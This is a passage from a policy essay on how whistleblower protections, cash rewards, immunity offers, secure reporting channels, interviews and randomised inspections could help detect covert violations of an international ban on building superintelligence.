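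SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover child safety. California's general law would apply only if she reasonably believed the launch was illegal. Under either law, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Ganz and Koch would go further and treat any dismissal within 90 days of a report as retaliation by default. This would help people whose employers act quickly, but an employer could avoid the rule by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

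Non-disparagement terms still restrict former employees. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a policy director at Facebook, published a memoir in 2025 that described the company's dealings with China. Meta, Facebook's parent, took her to arbitration over her severance agreement, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Meta says the book mixes old claims with false accusations, and that it dismissed her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour. The Public Press reports that Meta employees who made allegations of this kind faced years of unemployment and financial hardship, despite extensive press coverage.

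Voicing general concern about AI has become much safer. In July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That is a hundred times as many as signed the 2024 letter. But chief executives signed too, so signing carried little risk, and nobody had to accuse an employer of anything. The number is better evidence of how many researchers take the danger seriously than of how many would report a violation.

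### When the government runs the project

All these laws rely on the state to take the whistleblower's side against an employer. In a covert state project, the state is the employer and secrecy law replaces the non-disclosure agreement.

In the United States, the Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give information about national defence to anyone not entitled to receive it, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Courts have not allowed defendants to argue that the disclosure served the public. Passing such information to a foreign government to help it can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty. Federal employees may lawfully report classified wrongdoing to an inspector general and, under certain conditions, to Congress. Although these recipients are part of the same state, they may oppose the officials who ordered the project. *November 2026 US Tech Policy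 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Democratic majority eager to investigate technology companies and their ties to the White House. If a president hid a project from such a Congress, a whistleblower could expose the violation by reporting it there, without contacting a foreign official.

Recent US proposals would strengthen protection for some people who work for the government and could weaken it for others. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' employees from reprisals ordered by federal officials (Congressional Record, 2026). This matters because a secret project would probably rely on contractors. But in September the administration was considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements for federal staff, and Virginia Democrats responded with a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if they were disciplined for violating such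 agreements (Wagner, 2026).

European law has the same gap. The Whistleblower Directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so a French engineer on a secret defence project would have no breach of the Act to report.

Chinese law protects informants in some circumstances. The constitution gives citizens the right to report officials who break the law and forbids retaliation. Under the criminal code, officials who retaliate face up to seven years in prison in serious cases. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system to reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks to regulators. The guidance concerned the regulation of businesses, but in principle it covered risks as well as illegal acts, as the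 AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. A Chinese engineer who discovered that a private company was breaking the ban might have official support, provided the government wanted to enforce the ban.

Sending information out of China, however, can be a crime. Under Article 111 of the criminal code, anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to organisations or people abroad normally faces five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. Another article allows the death penalty where the harm is extreme. Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, intelligence includes non-public matters that affect national security or interests, even if nobody has classified them. The law on state secrets, revised in 2024, also covers science and technology. The location of an undeclared data centre would very probably count as a state secret or intelligence.

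Rotblat wanted a law requiring people to report to an international body. China also has a legal duty to report, but it would work against a whistleblower. Its Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, requires citizens who discover spying to report it to the state security authorities. A colleague who learned that an engineer had written to the verification body would arguably have to report the engineer.

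Chinese insiders sometimes speak out. In July 2025 an anonymous person who claimed to work at Huawei published an account on the software site GitHub, alleging that one of the company's teams had copied rivals' AI models and tried to hide it. Huawei said it had followed normal practice in using open-source code. The writer accused colleagues rather than the state, and hoped that Huawei's own chips would succeed. The case shows that someone loyal to an employer may still expose it, but it offers little evidence about who would reveal a government secret.

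### What Article X promises

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* is meant to override these secrecy laws. Its Article X protects anyone with relevant information, including employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, along with family members and close associates who help them or are at risk. It covers reports of past, ongoing or planned violations. It also covers reports of other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so it would apply to dangers not foreseen when the ban was written.

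States would have to prevent almost every kind of retaliation, from dismissal and blacklisting to criminal charges, travel restrictions and violence. Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements would have no force against a protected report. Other states would have to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents and help them travel safely. Mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing a protected identity without authorisation, would itself violate the treaty.

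The protection applies to people who provide "credible information" in good faith. This leaves some doubt about whether it covers a researcher who honestly reports a colleague's work but is wrong about whether the ban applies to it. The standard in the July 2026 guide, that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same, would be clearer and would protect people who make honest mistakes.

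The treaty would also need support in national law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts do not have to enforce a treaty unless its text makes it self-executing or Congress passes a law implementing it. Otherwise, Article X might be no defence for an American engineer on trial under the Espionage Act. A statute exempting reports to the verification body from the Espionage Act would be much stronger than the treaty alone, since a judge could dismiss the charges even if the president wanted a conviction. China could pass an equivalent law, but its courts answer to the Communist Party and would be unlikely to apply it against the leadership. The same clause would therefore protect Americans better than Chinese citizens, and American senators might object that their country was giving up more secrecy than its rival.

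A government that is secretly breaking the ban has little reason to honour whistleblower protections that it must enforce itself. It is already committing the most serious violation, so the lesser one of jailing an engineer would make little difference to it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter describes a report on verifying AI agreements that raised a similar concern. The report suggested that key staff could speak to inspectors in secure, neutral places, but warned that the state might still intimidate them.

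The clause on mistreatment could still help because, as Portnoy argued, suppressing informants is evidence of a violation. If an engineer disappeared soon after contacting inspectors, other states could demand an explanation. The government could say that the engineer had taken bribes, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether this was true. Several such arrests among people in the same specialty would be harder to explain. This only works if the verification body knows who its informants are, because an anonymous informant could disappear without anyone noticing.

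Asylum depends mainly on other governments, so a government that violates the ban cannot simply withdraw it. But, as Portnoy warned, that government still controls its own border. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Staff of a secret project would face stricter controls, and their relatives would probably remain at home, effectively as hostages.

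The case of Chen Guangcheng, a Chinese legal activist, shows how hard it is to protect a whole family. Chen escaped from house arrest in 2012 and reached the US embassy in Beijing. After negotiations between the two governments, he moved to New York with his wife and children. His nephew stayed behind and was sentenced to more than three years in prison for injuring officials who had broken into the family's home while searching for Chen. Article X would count the nephew as an associated person, but only the Chinese government could have protected him.

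Asylum for reporting could also attract people who only want to emigrate. Some might invent a secret project to qualify, and each false claim would use up inspectors' time and damage relations between the states involved. To get people to safety quickly and still check their claims, the receiving state might give temporary protection at once and decide on permanent residence after inspectors had investigated.

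The protections would work best for people outside the violator's territory, such as a foreign engineer who helped install a cooling system, a supplier in Taiwan, or a former project member now working in Europe. Their own governments could keep the promises in Article X, although relatives in the violating state would remain exposed. The protections would also work for insiders at companies or private groups breaking the ban against their government's wishes, because that government would want their reports. For someone still inside a covert state project, the main protection would be secrecy about who made the report.

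## Paying people to report

Legal protection can reduce what people lose by reporting a violation, and a reward can help make up for the rest. Some early plans for nuclear disarmament included rewards. Clark and Sohn wanted the UN General Assembly to write rules for paying people who informed the inspection service. According to Rotblat, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1961 that the accused government should pay the informant $1 million, tax-free, and that the informant should return it if the information turned out to be wrong. That would be roughly $11 million at today's prices.

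Rotblat doubted that money was a suitable incentive for reporting. He accepted that it might help in some cases and that informants should get their expenses back. But he wanted people to report because they felt morally obliged to, and he feared that rewards would encourage false reports.

The United States has offered a reward of this kind since 1955. Under the Atomic Weapons Rewards Act, the government can pay up to $500,000 for information that leads it to an atomic weapon, or the nuclear material for one, that someone has illegally brought into the country or made there. A foreign informant can also get permission to live in the United States. There seems to be no public record of a payment. That may be because nobody has smuggled in a bomb or because few people have heard of the offer, so the law's history doesn't show whether rewards work.

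### The SEC's programme

Scher proposes modelling rewards for reporting secret AI projects on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Congress created the programme in 2010, and it has since paid out over $2 billion. To qualify, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The reward is 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects, paid from a fund financed by violators' penalties.

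The SEC sets the percentage case by case. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it pays more for important information and for help during the investigation, and less to people who waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. In the year to September 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

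The table shows the last three years, using figures from two law firm blog posts: Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) and Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026).

| Year to September | Awards | Total (millions) | Average (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 | $5.4 |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 | $1.3 |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 | $2.4 |

Awards are high on average, but very few people who send in a tip get one. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It made 48 awards, or roughly one for every 300 of the other 15,000 tips. The comparison is crude because the awards were for tips from earlier years and many tips are worthless. Of the people who claimed an award, the SEC paid about one in seven and turned down 275. An engineer with solid evidence would have better odds than that, but couldn't know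 how much better.

The odds of a reward also change with the agency's priorities. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. Smoak, whose firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become less generous despite the higher total for 2026. The pool that rewards come from is shrinking too. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline.

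Even successful whistleblowers wait a long time to be paid. The SEC first has to investigate, win or settle the case, and collect the money. The whistleblower then applies for an award, and staff make a preliminary recommendation before the commission decides. The programme's largest award, $279 million in May 2023, was for a tip about the telecoms company Ericsson, according to the Wall Street Journal, and came nearly three and a half years after Ericsson settled its case in December 2019. In fiscal 2025 one whistleblower won an award but received nothing, because the SEC had not collected any money from the violator. Someone who has just fled a secret AI project with their family would need money much sooner.

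### Evidence on whether rewards work

The best-known study of who exposes wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than the companies' auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). The SEC's reward programme did not yet exist. Ganz and Koch cite a much higher share, 40 per cent, for whistleblowers in other industries, so the share depends heavily on which frauds a study counts.

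Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. An American law, the False Claims Act, lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. Employees in health care can often use the law because the government pays for so much of the industry's work. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, against 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and nobody can study the frauds that stayed secret, but the gap is large. If rewards tripled each insider's yearly chance of reporting a secret AI project from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the chance that someone in a 150-person project would report it within three years would rise from 36 to 74 per cent.

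Price-fixing cartels are in some ways a closer parallel to a secret project, since the members all know they are breaking the law and depend on one another's silence. In 1993 the US Justice Department began promising immunity to the first company to confess before an investigation starts. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied the policy's effect using 20 years of American cartel prosecutions. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller looked at how the number of discoveries changed over time. Discoveries rose soon after the policy began and later fell below their old level, as they would if it first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Using a model, Miller estimated that the policy raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent and lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent.

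These are estimates from a model, but they suggest that immunity would be a cheap addition to cash rewards. A verification body could grant it to the first member of a secret project who reported the project, while the others faced prosecution. Everyone on the project would then have a reason to worry that a colleague might report first. The offer would mean little to people who expected their own government to protect them, so it would work best against companies and private groups.

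Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of undiscovered cases, because the experimenter sees every violation. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had volunteers play companies that could form illegal cartels and report each other. Fewer cartels formed when players could get immunity by confessing, but those that did form were more stable. When informants also received a reward, players reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

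*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested Rotblat's worry that money would crowd out conscience by giving participants the chance to report a manager whose lawbreaking harmed other people. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken participants' concern for what others thought of them. When participants knew that others would judge their decision, they were more likely to report if the public understood the harm and less likely if it did not. An informant on a secret AI project would therefore probably find it easier to come forward in a country where most people thought superintelligence was dangerous.

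Feldman and Lobel found some support for Rotblat's view in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), a survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees. When people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong, a reward could be unnecessary or even discourage them from reporting. This is compatible with Butler and colleagues' result if rewards mainly move people who are undecided. Feldman and Lobel asked people what they would do, whereas Butler and colleagues observed what participants did when small sums of real money were at stake.

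The evidence on false reports is less encouraging. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes an experiment in which employees could report an employer truthfully or invent an accusation to protect their own jobs. When employees only had to say they believed the wrongdoing had occurred to get protection, they made more true reports and more false ones. The players acting as prosecutors then became less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring evidence reduced the problem. The experiment tested protection rather than cash, but a possible reward of several million dollars would make false reports even more tempting.

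All these experiments involved small sums and no danger. No good study has tested whether people would risk prison for a reward.

### The insider's choice

A simple inequality shows how rewards and protection fit together. An insider who weighs the gains against the losses reports a violation when

qR + M > rL.

Here q is the chance that the informant actually receives the reward and R is its size. M is the moral value of reporting, expressed as the amount of money the person would give up to do it. The chance of retaliation is r, and L is what retaliation would cost. Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest reward that would persuade the person:

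R > (rL − M) / q.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.3, r is 0.5, L is $5 million and M is zero. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so the reward must exceed $2.5 million ÷ 0.3, or about $8.3 million. A loss of $5 million is about nine years of the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic. The table varies one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Change to the example | Reward needed (millions) |
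|---|---|
| None | $8.3 |
| Chance of retaliation falls to 0.2 | $3.3 |
| Loss falls to $3 million | $5.0 |
| Both of these | $2.0 |
| Insider would give up $1 million to report | $5.0 |
| Insider believes in the project (M is −$2 million) | $15.0 |
| Chance of payment falls to 0.1 | $25.0 |

Legal protection therefore greatly reduces the reward needed. Ganz and Koch recommend that employers who retaliate pay double the whistleblower's lost wages. Someone who earned $557,000 a year and was out of work for two years would receive about $2.2 million, which would cut the $5 million loss to nearly $3 million. If the chance of retaliation also fell to 0.2, perhaps because the person's name was kept secret, the reward needed would fall by three-quarters.

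Delays like the SEC's raise the reward needed. If the reward takes five years to arrive and the insider values money a year from now at 10 per cent less than money today, the $8.3 million has to become about $14.1 million. This assumes that the insider is indifferent to risk. Most people would want more than the break-even reward before accepting a 50 per cent chance of ruin for a 30 per cent chance of being paid.

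An offer of immunity encourages reporting because an insider who stays silent may be punished if somebody else exposes the project. If s is the chance of that exposure and P is the punishment, the insider reports when qR + M + sP > rL. With s at 0.2 and P equivalent to losing $5 million, the reward needed in the original example falls from $8.3 million to $5 million. Each new reason to expect a leak raises s, which makes the next insider more likely to report.

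A reward is a poor substitute for safety when reporting could lead to prison. Somebody who would not risk ten years in a Chinese jail for less than $50 million would need a reward of about $83 million at the same odds, and many people would refuse at any price. For insiders already abroad with their families safe, L might be small enough for a modest reward to work. But a verification body only needs to persuade a few people, so it should set the reward high enough for the most willing insider rather than the average one.

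### The bill on chip smuggling

Congress is already considering a bill to pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) in April 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, as Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House does not appear to have voted on it, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

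The *Issue Brief* on the bill from IAPS, an AI policy think tank that supports the plan, explains how it would work. Anyone, American or foreign, could report a violation anonymously to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. The bureau would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. If the report led to a penalty of more than $1 million, the person who made it would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty.

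Supporters often cite the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which unknowingly made more than 2.9 million chip parts for Huawei through front companies. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the violation came to light only after TechInsights, an independent research firm, examined a Huawei chip. By then, millions of chips had reached China. IAPS estimates that a $1 billion fine against TSMC could have led to a reward of up to $300 million under the bill.

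A more typical reward would be much smaller. IAPS puts the bureau's penalties since 2011 at a median of $29 million a year. In a median year, rewards of 10 to 30 per cent would total between $2.9 million and $8.7 million, shared among all the whistleblowers. That might still be enough. In March 2025, before the bill existed, Singapore authorities arrested three men over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

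The scheme is weakest against violators whom the bureau cannot fine. IAPS notes that much of the smuggling runs through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no American assets or be unable to pay a large penalty, so their employees would have little reason to expect a reward. IAPS replies that many important companies do have American assets, which is a good answer for a server maker that sells worldwide.

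### Who pays when a government cheats

Paying whistleblowers out of fines would not work well against a government. A state that was secretly building superintelligence would deny it and refuse to pay, so a fund like the SEC's would get no money from the most important case. Szilard's rule that the accused government must pay has the same flaw. States could fix this by depositing money with the verification body when they joined the ban, before any of them had a violation to hide.

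They could also pay from ordinary budgets, as the United States does under the 1955 law. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme works this way and paid $30 million to the informant who revealed the hiding place of Saddam Hussein's sons in 2003. The sums would be small by the standards of arms control. Ten rewards of $8.3 million would cost $83 million, less than half of what the BIS spends in a year.

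When a company breaks the ban, its fines and seized chips could pay for the reward. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s is worth roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, so a reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be about $31 million to $94 million. But a team doing banned research on eight chips has hardware worth only about $250,000, and 30 per cent of that is $75,000, which would persuade few engineers to risk their careers. People who report the violations that chip tracking is worst at finding would therefore get the smallest rewards. A fixed minimum reward for any confirmed violation would correct this.

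A percentage reward also grows with the project, so an insider could earn more by waiting to report. The SEC discourages this by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, but investors can still get some of their money back after a late report, whereas a late report of a superintelligence project may be useless. The verification body could instead pay the full amount for a report in the project's first year and less each year after. New recruits should get the full amount if they report within a few months of joining, or they would have less reason to report than the people who hired them.

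### Accusations of bribery

Paying insiders would look to many people like buying defectors. If an international body gave $8 million to a Chinese engineer, Beijing could say that the body's American funders had recruited a spy. American officials would say much the same if the money went to somebody at OpenAI. The payment could also discredit the evidence. A government that had hidden a data centre would point out that its accuser stood to become rich, and defence lawyers would make the same argument in court.

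The rules of a reward scheme could remove some of the suspicion about paying informants. Scher and colleagues put an executive council in charge of their draft agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, so both would have to approve a scheme before it started. The two countries could fund it equally and pay the same amount for a violation in either country. Rewards could be limited to breaches of the ban, with nothing for other military or commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues similarly have in mind programmes that encourage "narrowly scoped, non-public" reports. Intelligence agencies accept no such limits when they pay sources. Informants who wanted to protect their reputations could also refuse the money or give it away.

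Another reply is to pay only for confirmed reports. Inspectors would visit the site, and the case against the government would rest on the chips they found there rather than on the informant's word. The informant's motives would then hardly matter, because someone who reports for money can still give the correct location. This would work less well for restricted research, where there may be no chips to find and the evidence may be what colleagues said to each other.

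Some people are evidently willing to take money from a foreign authority for reporting. In fiscal 2025, China was among the top five sources of tips to the SEC from outside the United States. Those tips were about securities, though, and reporting a fraudulent company is far less dangerous than exposing a state secret.

Paying only on confirmation lowers q, because a government could refuse to admit the inspectors, and an engineer who had told the truth would then receive nothing. If the verification body treated every refusal as confirmation, people would have an incentive to report military bases that the government would keep closed for other reasons. Szilard's version avoids the problem by paying first and reclaiming the money later. With q close to 1, the reward needed in the example falls from $8.3 million to about $2.5 million. But it would be hard to recover the money from a liar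 who had spent it. A compromise would be to pay for relocation and living costs as soon as inspectors found a report credible, and to pay the rest once they had confirmed it.

### False and staged reports

Paying only for confirmed reports does not stop people from sending bad ones. The SEC pays only for successful cases, but two people sent it 44 per cent of its tips in fiscal 2025. Sending a tip takes little effort, so even a tiny chance of a reward may seem worth it. The SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, and it can permanently bar anyone who repeatedly makes frivolous award claims. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. A verification body could copy both rules, although neither would deter a government from flooding it with false reports to hide a true one.

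If rewards come from a public fund, people could profit by staging violations. Seventeen H100s cost about $530,000 and are enough to break the ban's limit on undeclared clusters. Somebody could hide them in a rival's building, report them and collect a fixed reward of several million dollars. IAPS thinks nobody would stage a chip-smuggling offence in order to report it, but its argument depends on the reward coming out of the penalty the offender pays.

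The verification body could refuse to pay anyone who had organised or financed a violation, and could keep the reward for reporting a small cluster below the value of the chips that inspectors would seize. Refusing to pay everyone who took part would go too far, because it would exclude nearly every insider on a secret project. The cartel experiment by Bigoni and colleagues tested a narrower exclusion, denying immunity only to ringleaders. This did not change how well the rules deterred cartels, but prices rose in the cartels that remained. Excluding the leaders of a secret AI project could similarly make them more committed to hiding it, and a leader would often be the witness who knew the most.

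## How a report reaches inspectors and how they test it

Legal protection and rewards don't help an engineer who can't get a message to the verification body. Whistleblowers often use encrypted internet tools. TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, hides the content of a message. A virtual private network (VPN) hides which sites someone visits, and Tor passes traffic through several volunteers' computers so that none of them can see both ends. Baker and colleagues point out that these tools don't protect people who may be on camera or whose computers may have hidden back doors. Security staff who can see the screen can read the message despite the encryption. China also blocks Tor, so trying to use it there may attract attention.

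Secret meetings are getting riskier too, because AI can search camera footage for people who have crossed paths with a suspected intelligence officer (Mulligan, *Espionage in Our AI Future*, 2026). But Mulligan, a former CIA officer, notes that a security service cannot investigate everyone who drops a paper cup to find the one spy who has hidden a message in it. So contact with inspectors is safest when it looks like something everybody does.

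### Visits that everyone makes

Baker and colleagues propose that employees visit inspectors in a building guarded by the verification body. Employers would have to send relevant staff there regularly, perhaps to an office nearby. Every visit would last the same time, whether or not the visitor had anything to report. An employer would know that an engineer had gone in, but not what the engineer had said. Wasil and colleagues also favour regular face-to-face interviews, because a determined government might otherwise stop employees from contacting inspectors.

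Inspectors would have to search visitors to the building for microphones, since an employer could order its staff to wear them. Visitors would also have to trust the people inside. If Chinese and American officials shared an office, a Chinese engineer might fear that someone there would inform Beijing. Baker and colleagues mention one possible compromise, a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

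Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff, because the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, too many for everyone to attend. Tor and similar tools may still be good enough for people who aren't closely watched, such as an electrician who did one job at a suspicious site.

An employer might leave people off the staff list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, ask visitors questions that someone in their job should be able to answer, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Impostors would also be alone with inspectors and could tell them about the deception.

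These checks suit a known company better than a covert state project. If inspectors don't know that a project exists, they have no staff list to check, and its scientists may have cover jobs elsewhere. To reach them, the verification body would have to invite everyone with the right skills. Interviewing 30,000 researchers twice a year, for 20 minutes each time, would take 20,000 hours a year, or only about a dozen full-time interviewers. But a government could say that some scientists were too busy with military work to attend, and inspectors would have to decide whether to believe it.

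Small specialities are the easiest for inspectors to cover. A government would probably need experts in attacking hardware to defeat monitoring devices on chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. Inspectors could plausibly talk to nearly all of them.

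### Checking an employer's claims without leaking secrets

Some employees have evidence of a violation without realising it. An engineer might know that a cluster spent six weeks training a model, but not that the company had declared the cluster idle. To notice the discrepancy, the engineer has to see the declaration, which may contain trade secrets that the company won't show to inspectors.

Baker and colleagues describe a simple way for an employee to check a company's declarations without showing them to an inspector. The company puts the declarations on an ordinary computer, including training code and a record of which projects used which chips. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work. A company representative and an inspector stay in the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The inspector knows that the employee has read those parts, and the company knows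 that the inspector hasn't. The company also can't see which lines made the employee pause.

The inspector may copy only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If it matches the hash of the declaration the company made elsewhere, the company has not prepared a separate, honest version for its staff.

The company and the verification body would also agree in advance what a protected report may contain. An employee could describe a violation and tell inspectors where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. Inspectors would have an agreed list of questions, and employees could tell their employer if inspectors pressed them for anything else.

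The method works best when the falsified records concern work that many honest people did. It would be less useful if only a few loyal employees knew the truth. Baker and colleagues accept that a state might get every accomplice to lie.

### Interviews, signed statements and lie detectors

Visits give willing people a chance to talk, and longer interviews also let inspectors test people who would rather not. Inspectors can ask two engineers separately about the same week and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues think that people who have agreed to lie may struggle to do so convincingly, but they call the effectiveness of interviews unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and notes that both have strong precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons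 Convention, for example, have the right to interview a facility's staff. Such precedents show that states will accept interviews, but not that interviews reliably expose people who lie.

Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. This would protect national secrets, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials, a problem inspectors also had with Iraqi scientists. It would be better for inspectors to speak briefly in private with every researcher and keep the supervised interviews for technical questions.

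Signed statements are cheaper than interviews. The regular employee statements that Scher proposes are modeled on the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects such declarations to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. A liar only has to sign a prepared text, but in an interview they have to answer questions they may not have expected. The threat of prosecution also means little if the government that would prosecute has ordered the lie. Statements are therefore more useful for checking companies whose government wants to enforce the ban. Employees could sign them in the verification body's building, where they could also say privately that the text was false.

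Reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more valuable, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* partly relies on better ones being developed. Current methods are far from good enough. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found in a report summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2021) that a polygraph can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance" when the questions concern a specific incident, but is not useful for screening. JASON thought little of voice stress analysis, and suggested that a cardboard box covered in foil would be a cheaper way to frighten people into honesty. Most newer methods, including thermal cameras, eye tracking and lasers that measure heartbeat, were unproven.

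AI has produced more impressive results in the laboratory. Mulligan cites a 2025 system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy by analysing their faces, eyes and head movements, but expects it to do worse in the field. The system relies partly on micro-expressions, brief and involuntary facial movements that the psychologist Jeff Kukucka told The Intercept (2020) research had found to be "rare and nondiagnostic".

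Even a test that is 98 per cent accurate could flag mostly innocent people in mass screening. Suppose inspectors test 30,000 researchers, of whom 150 work on a secret project. The test would correctly flag 147 of the 150, but also 597 innocent people, so about four out of five people flagged would be telling the truth. At 80 per cent accuracy, it would flag 120 guilty people and 5,970 innocent ones. Scher thinks that even weak signals could prompt further investigation. That seems reasonable for the 744 people flagged at 98 per cent accuracy, but not for the 6,090 flagged at 80 per cent.

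Scher would sponsor research into lie detection, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. For example, a cheating government could test every engineer who returned from a visit to inspectors by asking whether they had reported the project, and threaten anyone who refused to answer. Polygraphs work best on questions about a specific incident, like this one. Better lie detectors might therefore help a violator more than they helped inspectors.

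### Anonymous reports

Rotblat thought inspectors should disregard anonymous reports and check the good faith of the person reporting before they act. The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It instead requires reporting channels that people can use anonymously.

Rotblat's rule would make hoaxes harder, but it would also exclude some of the people with most to fear, who often know the most. Inspectors may be unable to ask the author of an anonymous report further questions, and they can't tell whether the author had access to the facts. This matters less if the report gives the address of a hidden data centre, because inspectors can check satellite images and power records without trusting the author. A report that a colleague described a forbidden training method over lunch is worth little without a witness whom inspectors can question. A sensible rule would be to accept anonymous reports but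 act only on those that inspectors can check independently.

A source's name can also be hidden from the public but known to someone. The SEC accepts anonymous tips submitted through a lawyer, who can pass on the agency's questions. But in a country that was breaking the ban, the lawyer might be no safer than the client. Routine visits offer a better compromise, because inspectors know who is talking without the employer finding out.

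Under the draft, states would set up their own reporting channels, linked to the international one. This could put informants in danger, because anyone who used a national channel to report their own government's covert project would be reporting it to that government. The verification body would need to advertise its own channel separately and explain when to use it.

### Why inspectors should not react to every report

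A secure channel does not protect an informant if the inspectors' behaviour exposes the informant. If ten people know about a hidden cluster and inspectors visit sites only after a report, the organisers will know when inspectors arrive that one of the ten has talked.

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) with an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a witness. The wrongdoer can't see whether the witness has sent a report, but can see whether the authority intervenes, and threatens to punish the witness if it does. If the authority intervenes after every report and never otherwise, the threat works very well, because the witness knows that only reporting will bring punishment. The wrongdoer also never has to carry out the threat if the witness keeps quiet. An authority that responds too readily to reports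 therefore stops receiving them.

The authority can weaken the threat by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes holding back after one. If it intervenes 75 per cent of the time after a report and 25 per cent of the time after silence, reporting raises the witness's risk of punishment by 50 percentage points instead of 100. Carrying out the threat also hurts the wrongdoer, who will punish loyal, silent witnesses a quarter of the time. In a secret AI project, that would mean losing scarce researchers and giving the rest a reason to talk.

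Random inspections of declared data centres could have a similar effect. Suppose that someone at a site reports a violation in 1 per cent of months, and that inspectors always visit in the same month. If they also visit at random in 1 per cent of the other months, about half of their visits will follow a report. Raising random visits to 10 per cent of the other months would cut that share to about 9 per cent. Organisers would then have much less reason to look for an informant after each visit.

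Inspectors cannot visit a hidden site at random because they don't know where it is. They could inspect several buildings in the same district instead, or wait until purchasing records or satellite images gave them another reason to go. Ignoring a quarter of true reports would be too dangerous under a superintelligence ban, but waiting a few weeks might be acceptable if the project had years left to run. The method protects people least in the smallest projects. If only three people know about banned research in an office, almost any visit will lead each of them to suspect the other two.

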